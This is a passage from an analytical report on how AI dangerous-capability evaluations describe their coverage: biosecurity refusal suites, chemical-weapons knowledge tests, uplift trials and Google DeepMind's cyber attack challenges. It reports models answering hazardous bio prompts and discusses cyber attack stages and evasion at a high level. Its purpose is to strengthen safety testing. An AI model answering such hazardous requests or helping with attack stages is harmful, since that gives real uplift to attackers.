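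The team divided the sets into 17, 12 and 24 themes. The published table gives each theme's name, short description, number of prompts and share of the whole suite. For the two hazardous sets, it also gives the percentage of prompts about "select agents", meaning pathogens and toxins on official control lists. The descriptions are more useful than the names alone because they show, for example, that "biosafety documentation" covers templates for laboratory risk assessments.

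This coverage description is about as detailed as the count table for the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, but it describes every theme, even the most sensitive. Marshall and colleagues also list how many prompts concern each select agent, and print nine prompts in full, three from each set. They leave the pathogen names visible in these examples, although the Frontier Model Forum recommends blacking them out.

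SecureBio holds back the rest of the prompts, but developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request them. It also keeps a hold-out set to detect whether a developer has trained on the test. It recorded the estimated skill of the person behind each prompt but published only the overall distribution, so a reader can't tell whether a particular theme has any prompts typical of an amateur.

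Leaking a refusal test does less direct harm than leaking a test of ability, because its prompts have no answer key. The scores are also less informative, since a model fails a hazardous prompt by giving any substantive answer, even a wrong or useless one. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of uplift.

### A gap shared by 52 models

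Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, running every prompt ten times. Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results by theme showed a weakness that was not visible in the overall scores.

Suppose a model counts as having answered a prompt if it refused in six or fewer of the ten runs. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 14 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Six of the 14 came from a single theme with 12 prompts, so it answered half of that theme's prompts and about 2% of the rest. The other models did worse on the theme, and 36 of the 52 answered all 12 prompts.

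The team replaced the theme's name with a code, presumably to avoid telling attackers where to look. Four of the most dangerous themes have 12 prompts each, so a reader can't identify this one by its prompt count. Such counts are usually harmless, but if a paper gives them for both named and anonymous themes, a unique count can reveal a hidden name.

The finding is also hard to dispute because the theme is unnamed. Marshall and colleagues call it a blind spot, and they may be right, but the developers may instead have considered the theme and decided it was safe to discuss. An outsider would need to know the theme to judge between these explanations.

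SecureBio plans to expand weak themes into separate, larger tests, according to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. It also now repeats the full test regularly because Marshall and colleagues found that refusals can change within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15.

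The charts in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) show mostly flat lines for October and early November. But they plot overall scores, which would fall by less than two percentage points if a model went from refusing every prompt in a seven-prompt theme to refusing none. Tracking results by theme would reveal the change.

### How much a small theme can show

Suppose a model refuses every prompt in a theme. Its true failure rate, the proportion of all such prompts that it would answer, might still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of the model refusing *n* independent prompts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

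*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The last column applies the formula to some of BioTIER's themes.

| Theme | Prompts | Share of suite | Upper bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating pathogens from environmental samples | 32 | 5.9% | 9% |
| Toxin generation and engineering | 26 | 4.8% | 11% |
| General weaponization | 20 | 3.7% | 14% |
| Biosafety documentation | 7 | 1.3% | 35% |
| Delivery by air | 5 | 0.9% | 45% |

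A model that would answer a third of requests about biosafety documentation could therefore still get a perfect score on that theme. A theme needs 59 prompts to bring the upper bound below 5%. Doing this for all 29 hazardous themes would take 1,711 prompts, more than four times the 398 that BioTIER has for them. Pooling the themes would give a much lower bound, but only on the average across themes, and the 12-prompt theme shows that an average can be very misleading.

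A small theme can reveal a gap much more reliably than it can rule one out. If a model answers all 12 prompts in a theme, the same reasoning implies that it would answer at least 78% of similar prompts, which is a serious weakness. If it refuses all 12, it might still answer up to 22% of similar prompts. Twelve prompts were enough to expose the shared gap, but they wouldn't be enough to show that a developer had fixed it.

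The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of everything someone might ask about the theme, but experts wrote BioTIER's prompts deliberately, reviewers had to agree on each one, and the team added more where its first analysis found gaps. Each of the 63 named select agents appears in at least two prompts, which suggests that the writers were trying to cover a whole list. The true uncertainty could be larger or smaller than the formula implies, so the bounds are only a rough guide to which themes are thinly covered.

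The prompts also have to be independent. Running each of seven prompts ten times produces 70 responses but still only seven prompts, and rewording a request doesn't create another independent prompt.

### Keeping the record when the prompt is secret

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), which measures how much hazardous detail models disclose, records which of its prompts belong together. Its 480 prompts cover six domains, each with four scenarios worded 20 ways. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no detailed disclosures in several domains. If the 80 prompts in one of those domains were independent, the upper bound on the model's rate of detailed disclosure there would be about 4%. If all 20 wordings of a scenario always produce the same result, the domain has only four independent items, and the bound is 53%.

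Zhu and colleagues calculate their margins of error from the 24 scenarios rather than the 480 prompts. They caution that these margins reflect variation among their own scenarios, not among all requests for misuse.

Each prompt has a code for its domain, scenario, type of framing and wording. When Zhu and colleagues redact the text, they keep this code, along with whether the model answered, refused or was blocked by the provider, a grade for how much the response disclosed, and other non-sensitive metadata. Outsiders could use these records to count the scenarios in each domain, recalculate the results, and check whether a few scenarios account for most of the failures. Qualified researchers may be able to see the original text under controlled access.

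BioTIER's metadata includes each prompt's theme, the type of pathogen and the user's estimated skill, but Marshall and colleagues published only summaries. If SecureBio released a record for each prompt without its text, readers could check, for instance, whether the seven prompts on biosafety documentation all assume an expert. SecureBio would have to leave the codes for anonymous themes out of those records, or readers could match the codes to the names.

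One field in BioDisclose needs more care. For each scenario, Zhu and colleagues defined five details that would make an answer more specific or more useful. Publishing those details, even without the prompt, would come close to publishing the expert shortlist that Bostrom warned about. It would be much safer to publish only the number of details each response revealed, which would still show how serious the disclosure was.

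## Chemical weapons suites: few tests and little description

SecureBio's tables have no close equivalent for chemical weapons. The most detailed public breakdown of chemical questions dates from 2024, and some developers still use those questions as their only chemical test.

### The chemistry questions in WMDP

The questions belong to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants wrote a threat model for each field, then questions that an attacker might face. The chemical threat model, which includes explosives, has five stages: obtaining materials, making the weapon, purifying and checking it, transporting it undetected, and using it.

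The paper's table lists 412 chemistry questions. The released set has 408, about a ninth of the benchmark, according to the counts in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold such knowledge. The last column here uses Li and colleagues' definitions to match each category to a stage.

| Category | Questions | Share | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 | 32% | None |
| Synthesis | 78 | 19% | Making |
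| Deployment mechanisms | 65 | 16% | Using |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 10% | Mostly none |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 | 10% | Obtaining materials |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | 5% | Purifying and checking |
| Purification | 20 | 5% | Purifying and checking |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | 4% | Transporting, and parts of other stages |

About two-fifths of the questions do not clearly belong to any stage. Transport shares a category of 15 questions with covert purchasing and avoiding legal liability. This is the smallest category, yet it covers avoiding the authorities' attention, which Li and colleagues say an attacker has to do at every stage. The B3 trial also covered little operational security.

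### What the filter removed

Li and colleagues wanted questions that were safe to publish, so they aimed for knowledge close to what an attacker would need. In procurement and synthesis, where some questions are far more hazardous than others, they collected questions near the boundary of hazardous knowledge. The team then dropped anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each chemistry and biology question, and outside lawyers helped assess the benchmark against US export controls.

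This process makes the benchmark least informative about the knowledge that would help an attacker most. The table counts only the questions the experts kept, so it can't show how much is missing. It would show 78 whether they removed five synthesis questions or two hundred. Publishing the number removed from each category would help readers without giving attackers much help.

Li and colleagues partly checked the assumption that public questions can stand in for rejected ones, but only for biology. They kept 122 rejected questions as a private set and tested two models on them. Both models scored about the same on the private and public questions, which suggests the public ones were a fair substitute. The paper reports no such check for chemistry, where the assumption is riskier because hazard varies widely within a topic.

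They argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference was useful while models still scored low. In 2024, GPT-4 answered 59.7% of the chemistry questions correctly, against 25% for guessing. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models, and all of them beat the human expert score of 43.3%, which came from only two people. The best model scored 79.4%.

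A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out that a model can answer detailed questions about chemical precursors without being able to design a workable synthesis route or a means of delivery. It recommends tests in which the model designs a toxic molecule or proposes a synthesis, scored on measures such as predicted toxicity and feasibility. Such tests would come much closer to measuring the ability needed to make a weapon. But every successful answer would be hazardous, so the testers would have to protect the models' output as well as the tasks.

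### Many questions, few about weapons

WMDP is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses only the WMDP chemistry questions to assess the model's chemical weapons risk, and acknowledges that they measure knowledge, not the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. For biological weapons, the report uses knowledge tests, agent tests, refusal tests and an uplift trial.

Shanghai AI Lab used more chemical questions than this, all from public sets.

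| Test set | Questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | Knowledge relevant to weapons and explosives |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 675 | Knowledge of toxicity and chemical safety |
| SciKnowEval, molecular toxicity | 870 | Predicting whether a substance is toxic |
| SciKnowEval, harmful questions | 454 | Refusal |
| SOSBench, chemistry | 600 | Refusal |

These add up to 3,007 questions, but only the 408 from WMDP come from a threat model with stages. Chemistry also has far larger public sets. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) mentions one, ChemSafetyBench, with more than 30,000 samples. A large total is weak evidence of coverage if most questions concern the safe handling of chemicals in general.

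The report sets out six stages for a biological attack and tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. It does neither for chemistry. It adapts its account of who might misuse chemical knowledge from a framework written for biology. The next edition that covered new models, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), assesses five areas of risk, which don't include biology or chemistry.

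### An uplift trial that publishes its stages

The fullest recent description of a chemical test comes from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, one of the companies behind B3. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people with limited training planned attacks on paper. The trial had separate participants and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

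The participants in the chemical test had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in it. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The testers chose the chemical and the target, and the participants planned the remaining stages: acquiring resources, producing the chemical, weaponizing it, deploying it, and protecting themselves while evading defences.

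Forty-five people planned with a search engine and then revised their plans with an AI model. Another 45 had the model from the start, bringing the total to 90 model-assisted chemical plans, and 47 had only the search engine. Experts scored the plans stage by stage without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Uplift in chemistry did not meet this standard. The model improved the operational side of revised plans but not their technical content.

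No developer's model report seems to describe its chemical testing in this much detail. A reader can see, for example, that the trial didn't test whether a model helps an attacker choose a chemical, because the testers chose it. The chain of stages is the same as for biology and doesn't list purification or checking the product, which account for 41 questions in WMDP's table.

All 137 chemical participants also appear to have worked on the same scenario. If so, the 90 plans are all attempts at one task, and the result might have been different with another chemical or target.

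### The domain missing from Anthropic's tests

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, assessed AI companies' safety practices in its December 2025 index. It found that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biological risks and included no chemical tests, internal or external.

The previous edition of the index, from July 2025, missed this. Under "Bio + Chem", the Future of Life Institute entered "Yes ('CBRN')" for Claude Opus 4 and praised the high level of detail. The entry listed ten evaluations, of which eight were plainly biological and two were expert red-teaming exercises. The compilers had noticed that chemical tests were missing for OpenAI's o3, which they marked "Yes ('Bio')" in the same row, so Anthropic's "CBRN" label probably misled them about Claude.

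Anthropic's reports from this period fit the later finding. The CBRN section of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes threat models focused on biological risks. The contents list of a later report shows a heading for chemical risks on page 120, the same page as radiological and nuclear risks and the start of the biology section. The biological results run from page 122 to page 132.

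The finding is now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a heading for "biological and chemical" results from evaluations run by people, but its heading for automated tests still mentions only biology. The assessment of chemistry therefore depends on expert judgement, and the MCNAIR review counted only three people who had rated the model's help with chemistry.

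The same report includes an organic chemistry test but lists it among the model's life sciences capabilities, almost 200 pages after the weapons evaluations. Skill in organic chemistry may well be relevant to making a chemical weapon. Anthropic could say whether the result affected its judgement of chemical risk and, if it didn't, explain why.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index also listed few chemical tests by other developers. WMDP was the only one it recorded for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Experts had also asked Gemini open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not chemical ones.

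### Why developers test chemistry less

Anthropic says it focused first on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. Shanghai AI Lab gives more reasons, including low cost, ease of concealment and capacity for social disruption. These are good reasons to put biology first. A contagious pathogen, unlike a chemical, can spread far beyond where it is released.

They are weaker reasons for leaving chemistry out. Risk depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed as well as on the worst possible outcome. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with chemical weapons in the 1990s, but its biological attacks failed.

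Biological results also cannot substitute for chemical ones. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical plans it had helped with, compared with 19% of the biological ones. Material uplift appeared only in the radiological domain. These results support the study's conclusion that "each domain must be evaluated independently".

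Another reason for concern, according to Shanghai AI Lab, is that models have weaker safeguards for chemistry than for biology, but the lab's evidence is mixed. It tested 21 configurations of 18 models, and all 21 refused SciKnowEval's harmful questions less often in chemistry than in biology. GPT-4o, for instance, refused 10.4% of the chemical questions and 93.3% of the biological ones. But on SOSBench, 18 of the 21 refused more often in chemistry, including GPT-4o, which refused 76.4% of the chemical questions and 56.0% of the biological ones.

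One possible explanation is that many of SciKnowEval's chemical questions are fairly harmless, so answering them is reasonable. A breakdown of both sets by topic and severity would help settle this. Without one, the claim that chemical safeguards are weaker depends on which test a reader trusts.

### What a combined label can hide

Anthropic's CBRN heading included chemistry when the company had no chemical tests, so chemistry was an empty category, like alarms in the burglary example.

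How much this matters depends on what the developer concludes. A developer can conclude that a model has dangerous chemical *or* biological ability with evidence of only one. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in its combined "Biological and Chemical" category, and every test that the Future of Life Institute listed for it was biological. Those tests were enough for that conclusion, but they left the model's chemical ability unknown.

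A developer needs evidence about both chemical and biological weapons to conclude that a model lacks dangerous ability in the combined category. For Mythos 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic judged the two together and concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. Strong biological results are enough to support the first conclusion. The second also needs evidence about chemical weapons, because even perfect biological tests would leave open whether the model could help a team develop a new chemical weapon.

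Combined labels also make it harder to tell what the safeguards cover. In the summary of its September report, Anthropic assesses "chemical and biological risks", then says that Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general release, has the same "biological safeguards" as Fable 5. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic refers to "chemical and biological misuse protections". The difference may be only loose wording, but a reader of the two summaries can't be sure that Fable 5.1 has chemical safeguards.

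Developers could avoid the problem by listing the number and type of tests for each domain separately, including domains with none. The Beam report gives chemical weapons their own heading, so readers can see at once that its chemical assessment depends on a single public test, and a listed zero would show just as clearly that there were no chemical tests.

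## Google DeepMind's mapping of cyber tasks to the stages of an attack

A zero in such a list is not necessarily a fault. A developer may leave a stage of an attack untested because attackers already find it easy and an AI model's help would make little difference. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built a Google DeepMind test suite around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They identified the stages that cost attackers most and designed tasks to test those. They also published some of their cost estimates, so readers can check whether the tasks cover the most costly stages.

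### From recorded misuse to 50 challenges

The first of the method's four steps is to choose which attacks to study. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Its analysts had examined activity in Gemini, Google's model, and found known hacking groups from more than 20 countries using it. The paper lists 30 examples, sorted by the stages of the Cyber Kill Chain. Many are routine, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, or finding sensitive documents in large datasets.

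Records like these show what attackers want from AI, which a panel of experts can only guess. But they show attempts rather than successes, and only the attempts that Google noticed. Attackers also don't ask for help they assume a model can't give, so a better model may matter a great deal at a stage with few records.

The team used these records, incident databases, security companies' reports and expert advice to pick seven types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The paper lists only six: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic), interception of communications, SQL injection (attacking a website's database through its input fields), and zero-day attacks, which use previously unknown flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Estimating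 the cost of the same attacks with each new model would show how much cheaper AI had made them.

The second step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. Difficulty here includes the time, labour, and expertise a stage requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. In the third step, the team and outside organisations wrote 50 new capture-the-flag challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. In some, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it must carry out an operation without alerting security software, or reach a goal in a simulated network of several machines.

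The last step is to run the challenges and combine the results into a "cost differential score", possibly with more weight on the more important stages. The main results are solve rates, not this score. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack or give significant help with a high-impact one.

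### Equal counts, unequal stages

Suppose the burglary company replaces its suite with 60 new tasks, 12 for each stage, and asks experienced burglars how much of a first-timer's effort goes into each stage.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of tasks | Share of effort | Tasks in proportion to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a house | 12 | 20% | 5% | 3 |
| Getting in | 12 | 20% | 30% | 18 |
| Searching | 12 | 20% | 5% | 3 |
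| Leaving | 12 | 20% | 10% | 6 |
| Selling the goods | 12 | 20% | 50% | 30 |

This suite's tasks are spread evenly across the stages, but many would have to move to match the effort each stage takes. Selling the goods takes half the effort but has a fifth of the tasks, while choosing a house and searching it together take a tenth of the effort and have two-fifths of the tasks.

The total score is misleading too, because a less useful model can score higher. Suppose one model solves every task about choosing, searching and leaving, and nothing else. It scores 36 out of 60, but even if it took over those stages completely, it would save the burglar only 20% of the effort. Another model that solves only the selling tasks scores 12 out of 60, but could save 50%.

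A better total multiplies each stage's share of the effort (*w*) by the fraction of that effort the model saves (*a*), then adds up the results:

saving = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅

If results vary equally from task to task at every stage, the company gets the most precise estimate of this total by dividing tasks among the stages in proportion to *w*, as in the last column. That suite would have only three tasks on searching. Three tasks show very little, but a mistake about searching could change the estimated saving by at most five percentage points. A reader who saw only the task counts would reasonably call searching thinly covered, and couldn't tell how little it can affect the estimate.

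An outsider therefore needs the weights as well as the counts, and evidence for the weights. Without that evidence, a developer could excuse neglecting any stage by claiming that it takes attackers little effort.

### Thirteen attacks and ten experts

Google DeepMind's weights come from a survey of ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated the days of work and the money needed to repeat each stage of two attacks. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks and compared their estimates. One expert assessed each of the other six, and a second commented afterwards. The estimates were for a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least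 10% of an attack's total cost.

The table compares their averages with the 32 challenges that the paper lists by stage.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Listed challenges | Share of listed challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 | 5 | 15.6% |
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 | 8 | 25.0% |
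| Installation | 3.2% | 2 | 3 | 9.4% |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 | 4 | 12.5% |

Weaponization means preparing the malicious code, and exploitation means using a flaw to run it on the target's system. Command and control is the hidden channel the attacker uses to communicate with that system. Actions on objectives are the steps that carry out the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

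The percentages appear to be averages over all 13 attacks, because they add up to 100.5%, which is close enough to 100% to be explained by rounding. One passage in the paper suggests that the averages include only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck, but that can't be true of the percentages, because four of them are below the 10% that defines a bottleneck.

These weights are averages over only thirteen attacks. Leaving out SolarWinds reduces the figure for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11.0%, so that stage must have accounted for about 97% of the SolarWinds attack's cost (13 × 17.6 − 12 × 11.0 = 96.8). A suite designed around these weights could have looked quite different if the team had replaced one attack with another.

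If the 32 listed challenges were divided among the stages in proportion to cost, weaponization would have about 11 and exploitation about three. Weaponization actually has four, and exploitation has eight. The other 18 challenges in the suite of 50 are variants of the 32, and the paper doesn't give their stages. If 14 of the 18 were variants of weaponization challenges, that stage would have its proportional share, 18 of 50. Exploitation would have more than its share even with no variants, because its eight listed challenges make up 16% of the suite.

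The mismatch between challenge counts and costs may be smaller than it looks. An expert estimating the cost of an attack may count finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it as weaponization. A capture-the-flag challenge often combines that work with running the code, so a tester might reasonably file it under exploitation. Together, weaponization and exploitation account for 46% of the cost and 37.5% of the listed challenges, which is much closer. Rodriguez and colleagues also say they aimed for "breadth of coverage" across the stages in their list, and they used the survey to check bottlenecks they had already proposed. They may not have meant to match the counts to the costs, although their argument for concentrating on bottlenecks supports doing so.

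The seven counts by stage also don't show how many challenges test evasion, meaning the ways an attacker avoids detection. The Cyber Kill Chain has no stage for evasion, because attackers need it throughout. Yet evasion is the subject the paper emphasises most. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that other suites neglect it, and they made it one of their three types of challenge.

### Expensive for whom?

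The weights are based on the effort each stage takes a professional. A stage that takes a Google specialist a day might stop an amateur altogether, but a suite based on the specialist's effort would include few tasks for that stage. The weights are therefore a better guide to how much AI would help skilled attackers than to whether it would create new attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues state this assumption, as the Frontier Model Forum advises, so anyone worried about amateurs can see that they need different weights.

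The weights also depend on how many targets the attacker has. The average cost was $206,700 for weaponization and $44,800 for reconnaissance. If attackers can reuse their code but must research each target separately, total reconnaissance costs exceed weaponization costs by the fifth target. The paper counts ease of repetition as part of cost, but the survey asked about single attacks. This limitation matters because Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that current models mainly give attackers more speed and scale.

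### Past attacks and moving bottlenecks

All 13 attacks in the survey happened, so someone thought each was worth the effort. AI could make other attacks worthwhile, and a survey of past attacks would miss them. For example, a fraud that needs weeks of personal conversation with each victim takes too many staff to try on a hundred thousand people at once. The basket of attack types is supposed to include expected future trends, but all six types on the paper's list are familiar, each with an example from 2017 or earlier. The misuse records are more up to date, but they too are limited to what attackers have already thought of trying.

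Bottlenecks also change as models improve. If we treat the averages in the table as the costs of one typical attack, using AI to cut the cost of weaponization by 90% would make the attack about a third cheaper. Weaponization would fall from 36% of the cost to 5%, and reconnaissance would rise from 19% to 28%. Exploitation and delivery would rise to 14% and 12%, moving both above the threshold for a bottleneck. A suite still arranged by the old costs would have more tasks on weaponization than on any other stage, even though weaponization would be only 5% of the new cost.

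Rodriguez and colleagues expected this, and say that the attack types, bottlenecks and tests all need continual updating. Updating the cost estimates would need another survey, because the experts imagined an attacker without AI and many attackers now have it. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes how far models have come, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges.

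### What later Gemini reports add

Google DeepMind's own challenges stopped being a demanding test in less than a year. According to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. That put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, a sign that a model may be approaching a critical level of ability. But it could not complete any of 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

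Solving 11 of the 12 single-stage tasks would have been a poor guide to whether Gemini 3 Pro could put the stages together. The score of zero is also limited evidence, because a model that fails 13 independent challenges might still be able to solve up to 21% of similar ones, by the same calculation as for BioTIER's small themes.

Google DeepMind did not publish how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each challenge. A model that always fails at the last stage is much closer to completing an attack than one that always fails at the first. The point of failure would also show the model's own bottlenecks, which may be quite different from the stages that human experts find demanding.

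The report says the new challenges expand the evaluations "to all seven key attack kill chains", meaning the seven types of attack, so the original 50 must have left out at least one type. Readers could not have found this gap from the counts by stage, because every stage had some challenges. Phishing or denial of service may have been missing, since neither appears in the names of the 32 listed challenges. Phishing would be awkward to test with capture-the-flag challenges because it depends on fooling a person.

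Even the new set has only 13 challenges for seven types, so at least one type has fewer than two unless some challenges belong to more than one type.

The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the challenges by four skills instead of seven stages: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security. Operational security covers evasion, which the seven stages don't include. But an attacker uses tools at nearly every stage, so readers can't match the published cost of each stage to a skill. The chart of results groups the challenges only by difficulty.

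Cyber capabilities have remained a concern in later Gemini models. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's February 2026 document, that model also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, still includes a section on cyber threat models alongside its assessment of the model's abilities. Meanwhile, models from other developers have become better at carrying out whole operations. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

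### Which parts of the mapping are public

Between them, the 2025 paper and the Gemini 3 Pro report make a good deal of the mapping public.

| Part of the mapping | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded misuse | The total, and 30 examples by stage | The number of records at each stage |
| Types of attack | Six of the seven | Which types the first 50 challenges covered |
| Stage costs | Averages over 13 attacks | How much of each stage AI could automate |
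| First 50 challenges | Short names and stages for 32 | The tasks, and the stages of the 18 variants |
| New challenges | The total, 13 | The number for each type of attack, and how far the model got |

Secrecy is clearly justified for the tasks and may also be for the automation estimates. The Gemini 3 Pro report says that Google DeepMind estimated what proportion of each stage AI could foreseeably automate, but it leaves out the figures. Those figures are the *a* in the burglary formula, so without them a reader knows where attacks are expensive but not where Google expects AI to make them cheaper. But attackers could use the figures to decide where to try AI first. An outside reviewer could check the figures privately.

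Leaving out the counts is harder to defend. A grid of the seven types of attack against the seven stages would show how many challenges fall in each cell. The stages and at least six of the types are already public, so an attacker would learn little from the grid except which combinations Google hadn't tested. Readers would have seen immediately that at least one type of attack had no challenges.

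## How hard the tasks are: difficulty in published accounts of cyber suites

Even a full grid of attacks and stages would not show how hard the challenges in each cell are. Cyber testers describe difficulty in several ways, partly because hacking competitions record how people performed. Some testers report how long the fastest team took, and others report how long skilled professionals need. Britain's AI Security Institute uses levels of expertise and the number of steps a model completes in a simulated network. The testing company Irregular has experts score each challenge after studying its solution.

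### The first team to finish

For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 challenges from professional-level competitions and looked up each one's first-solve time, which is how long it took for any team to solve it. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The suite is public, and the paper lists every task with its time and category, so a reader can group the times by category.

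| Category | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Web security | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Forensics | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Exploitation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole suite | 11 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

The upper rows show that most forensics tasks are quick and that exploitation has only two tasks, the harder of which took the first team 75 minutes. These differences aren't visible in the bottom row, which looks like a sensible spread. A developer could publish the same kind of table for a secret suite without naming any tasks.

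In 2024, teams' solve times predicted the models' results well. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without hints. Between them, the models solved eight of the 11 quickest tasks and none that had taken a team longer than 11 minutes. This limit was partly due to the test setup, which allowed 15 actions per task. American and British government testers allowed 100 actions, used a different agent program, and saw a model solve a task that had taken a team 75 minutes. The best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Anthropic's Mythos has since completed the whole suite.

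The times are less precise than they look. For the largest competition, HackTheBox, Zhang and colleagues measured times from the start of the event and used only the eight teams that solved every task. The seven quickest tasks have times of 2, 4, 6, 6, 7, 9 and 11 minutes. This is roughly what we would expect if teams were solving a series of two-minute tasks one after another, so the task listed at 11 minutes may have taken far less time.

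Another task, MOTP, has a listed time of 52 minutes. The organisers announced its first solvers 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event. Zhang and colleagues subtracted four hours because a second wave of challenges came out four hours in and MOTP was labelled "easy". If MOTP was in the first wave, its listed time should be more than five times as long.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* raises more general objections. Teams choose which challenges to attempt first, they live in different time zones, and some of the recorded time is spent running long calculations on a computer. Competitions also attract teams of different strength, so an hour in one is not equivalent to an hour in another.

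A first-solve time is also the fastest result from hundreds or thousands of teams, whose members can work in parallel, so it isn't directly comparable with ordinary working time. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took people six minutes, far below the figures for software engineering. When a reader pointed out the problem with first-solve times, Peters agreed that it could explain much of the difference, because those times had anchored many of the other estimates.

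### Timing skilled people

The non-profit METR pays professionals to do the same tasks it gives to models. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate.

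METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current suite of 228 tasks, which cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Thirty-one would take a person eight hours or more, but METR has human completion times for only five of those. About 85% of the tasks are private, so this is an example of publishing a difficulty distribution for a mostly secret suite.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

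*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is 1/2. The slope, *b*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task if its slope is 1, a two-hour task if its slope is 2, and a 15-minute task if its slope is 0.5.

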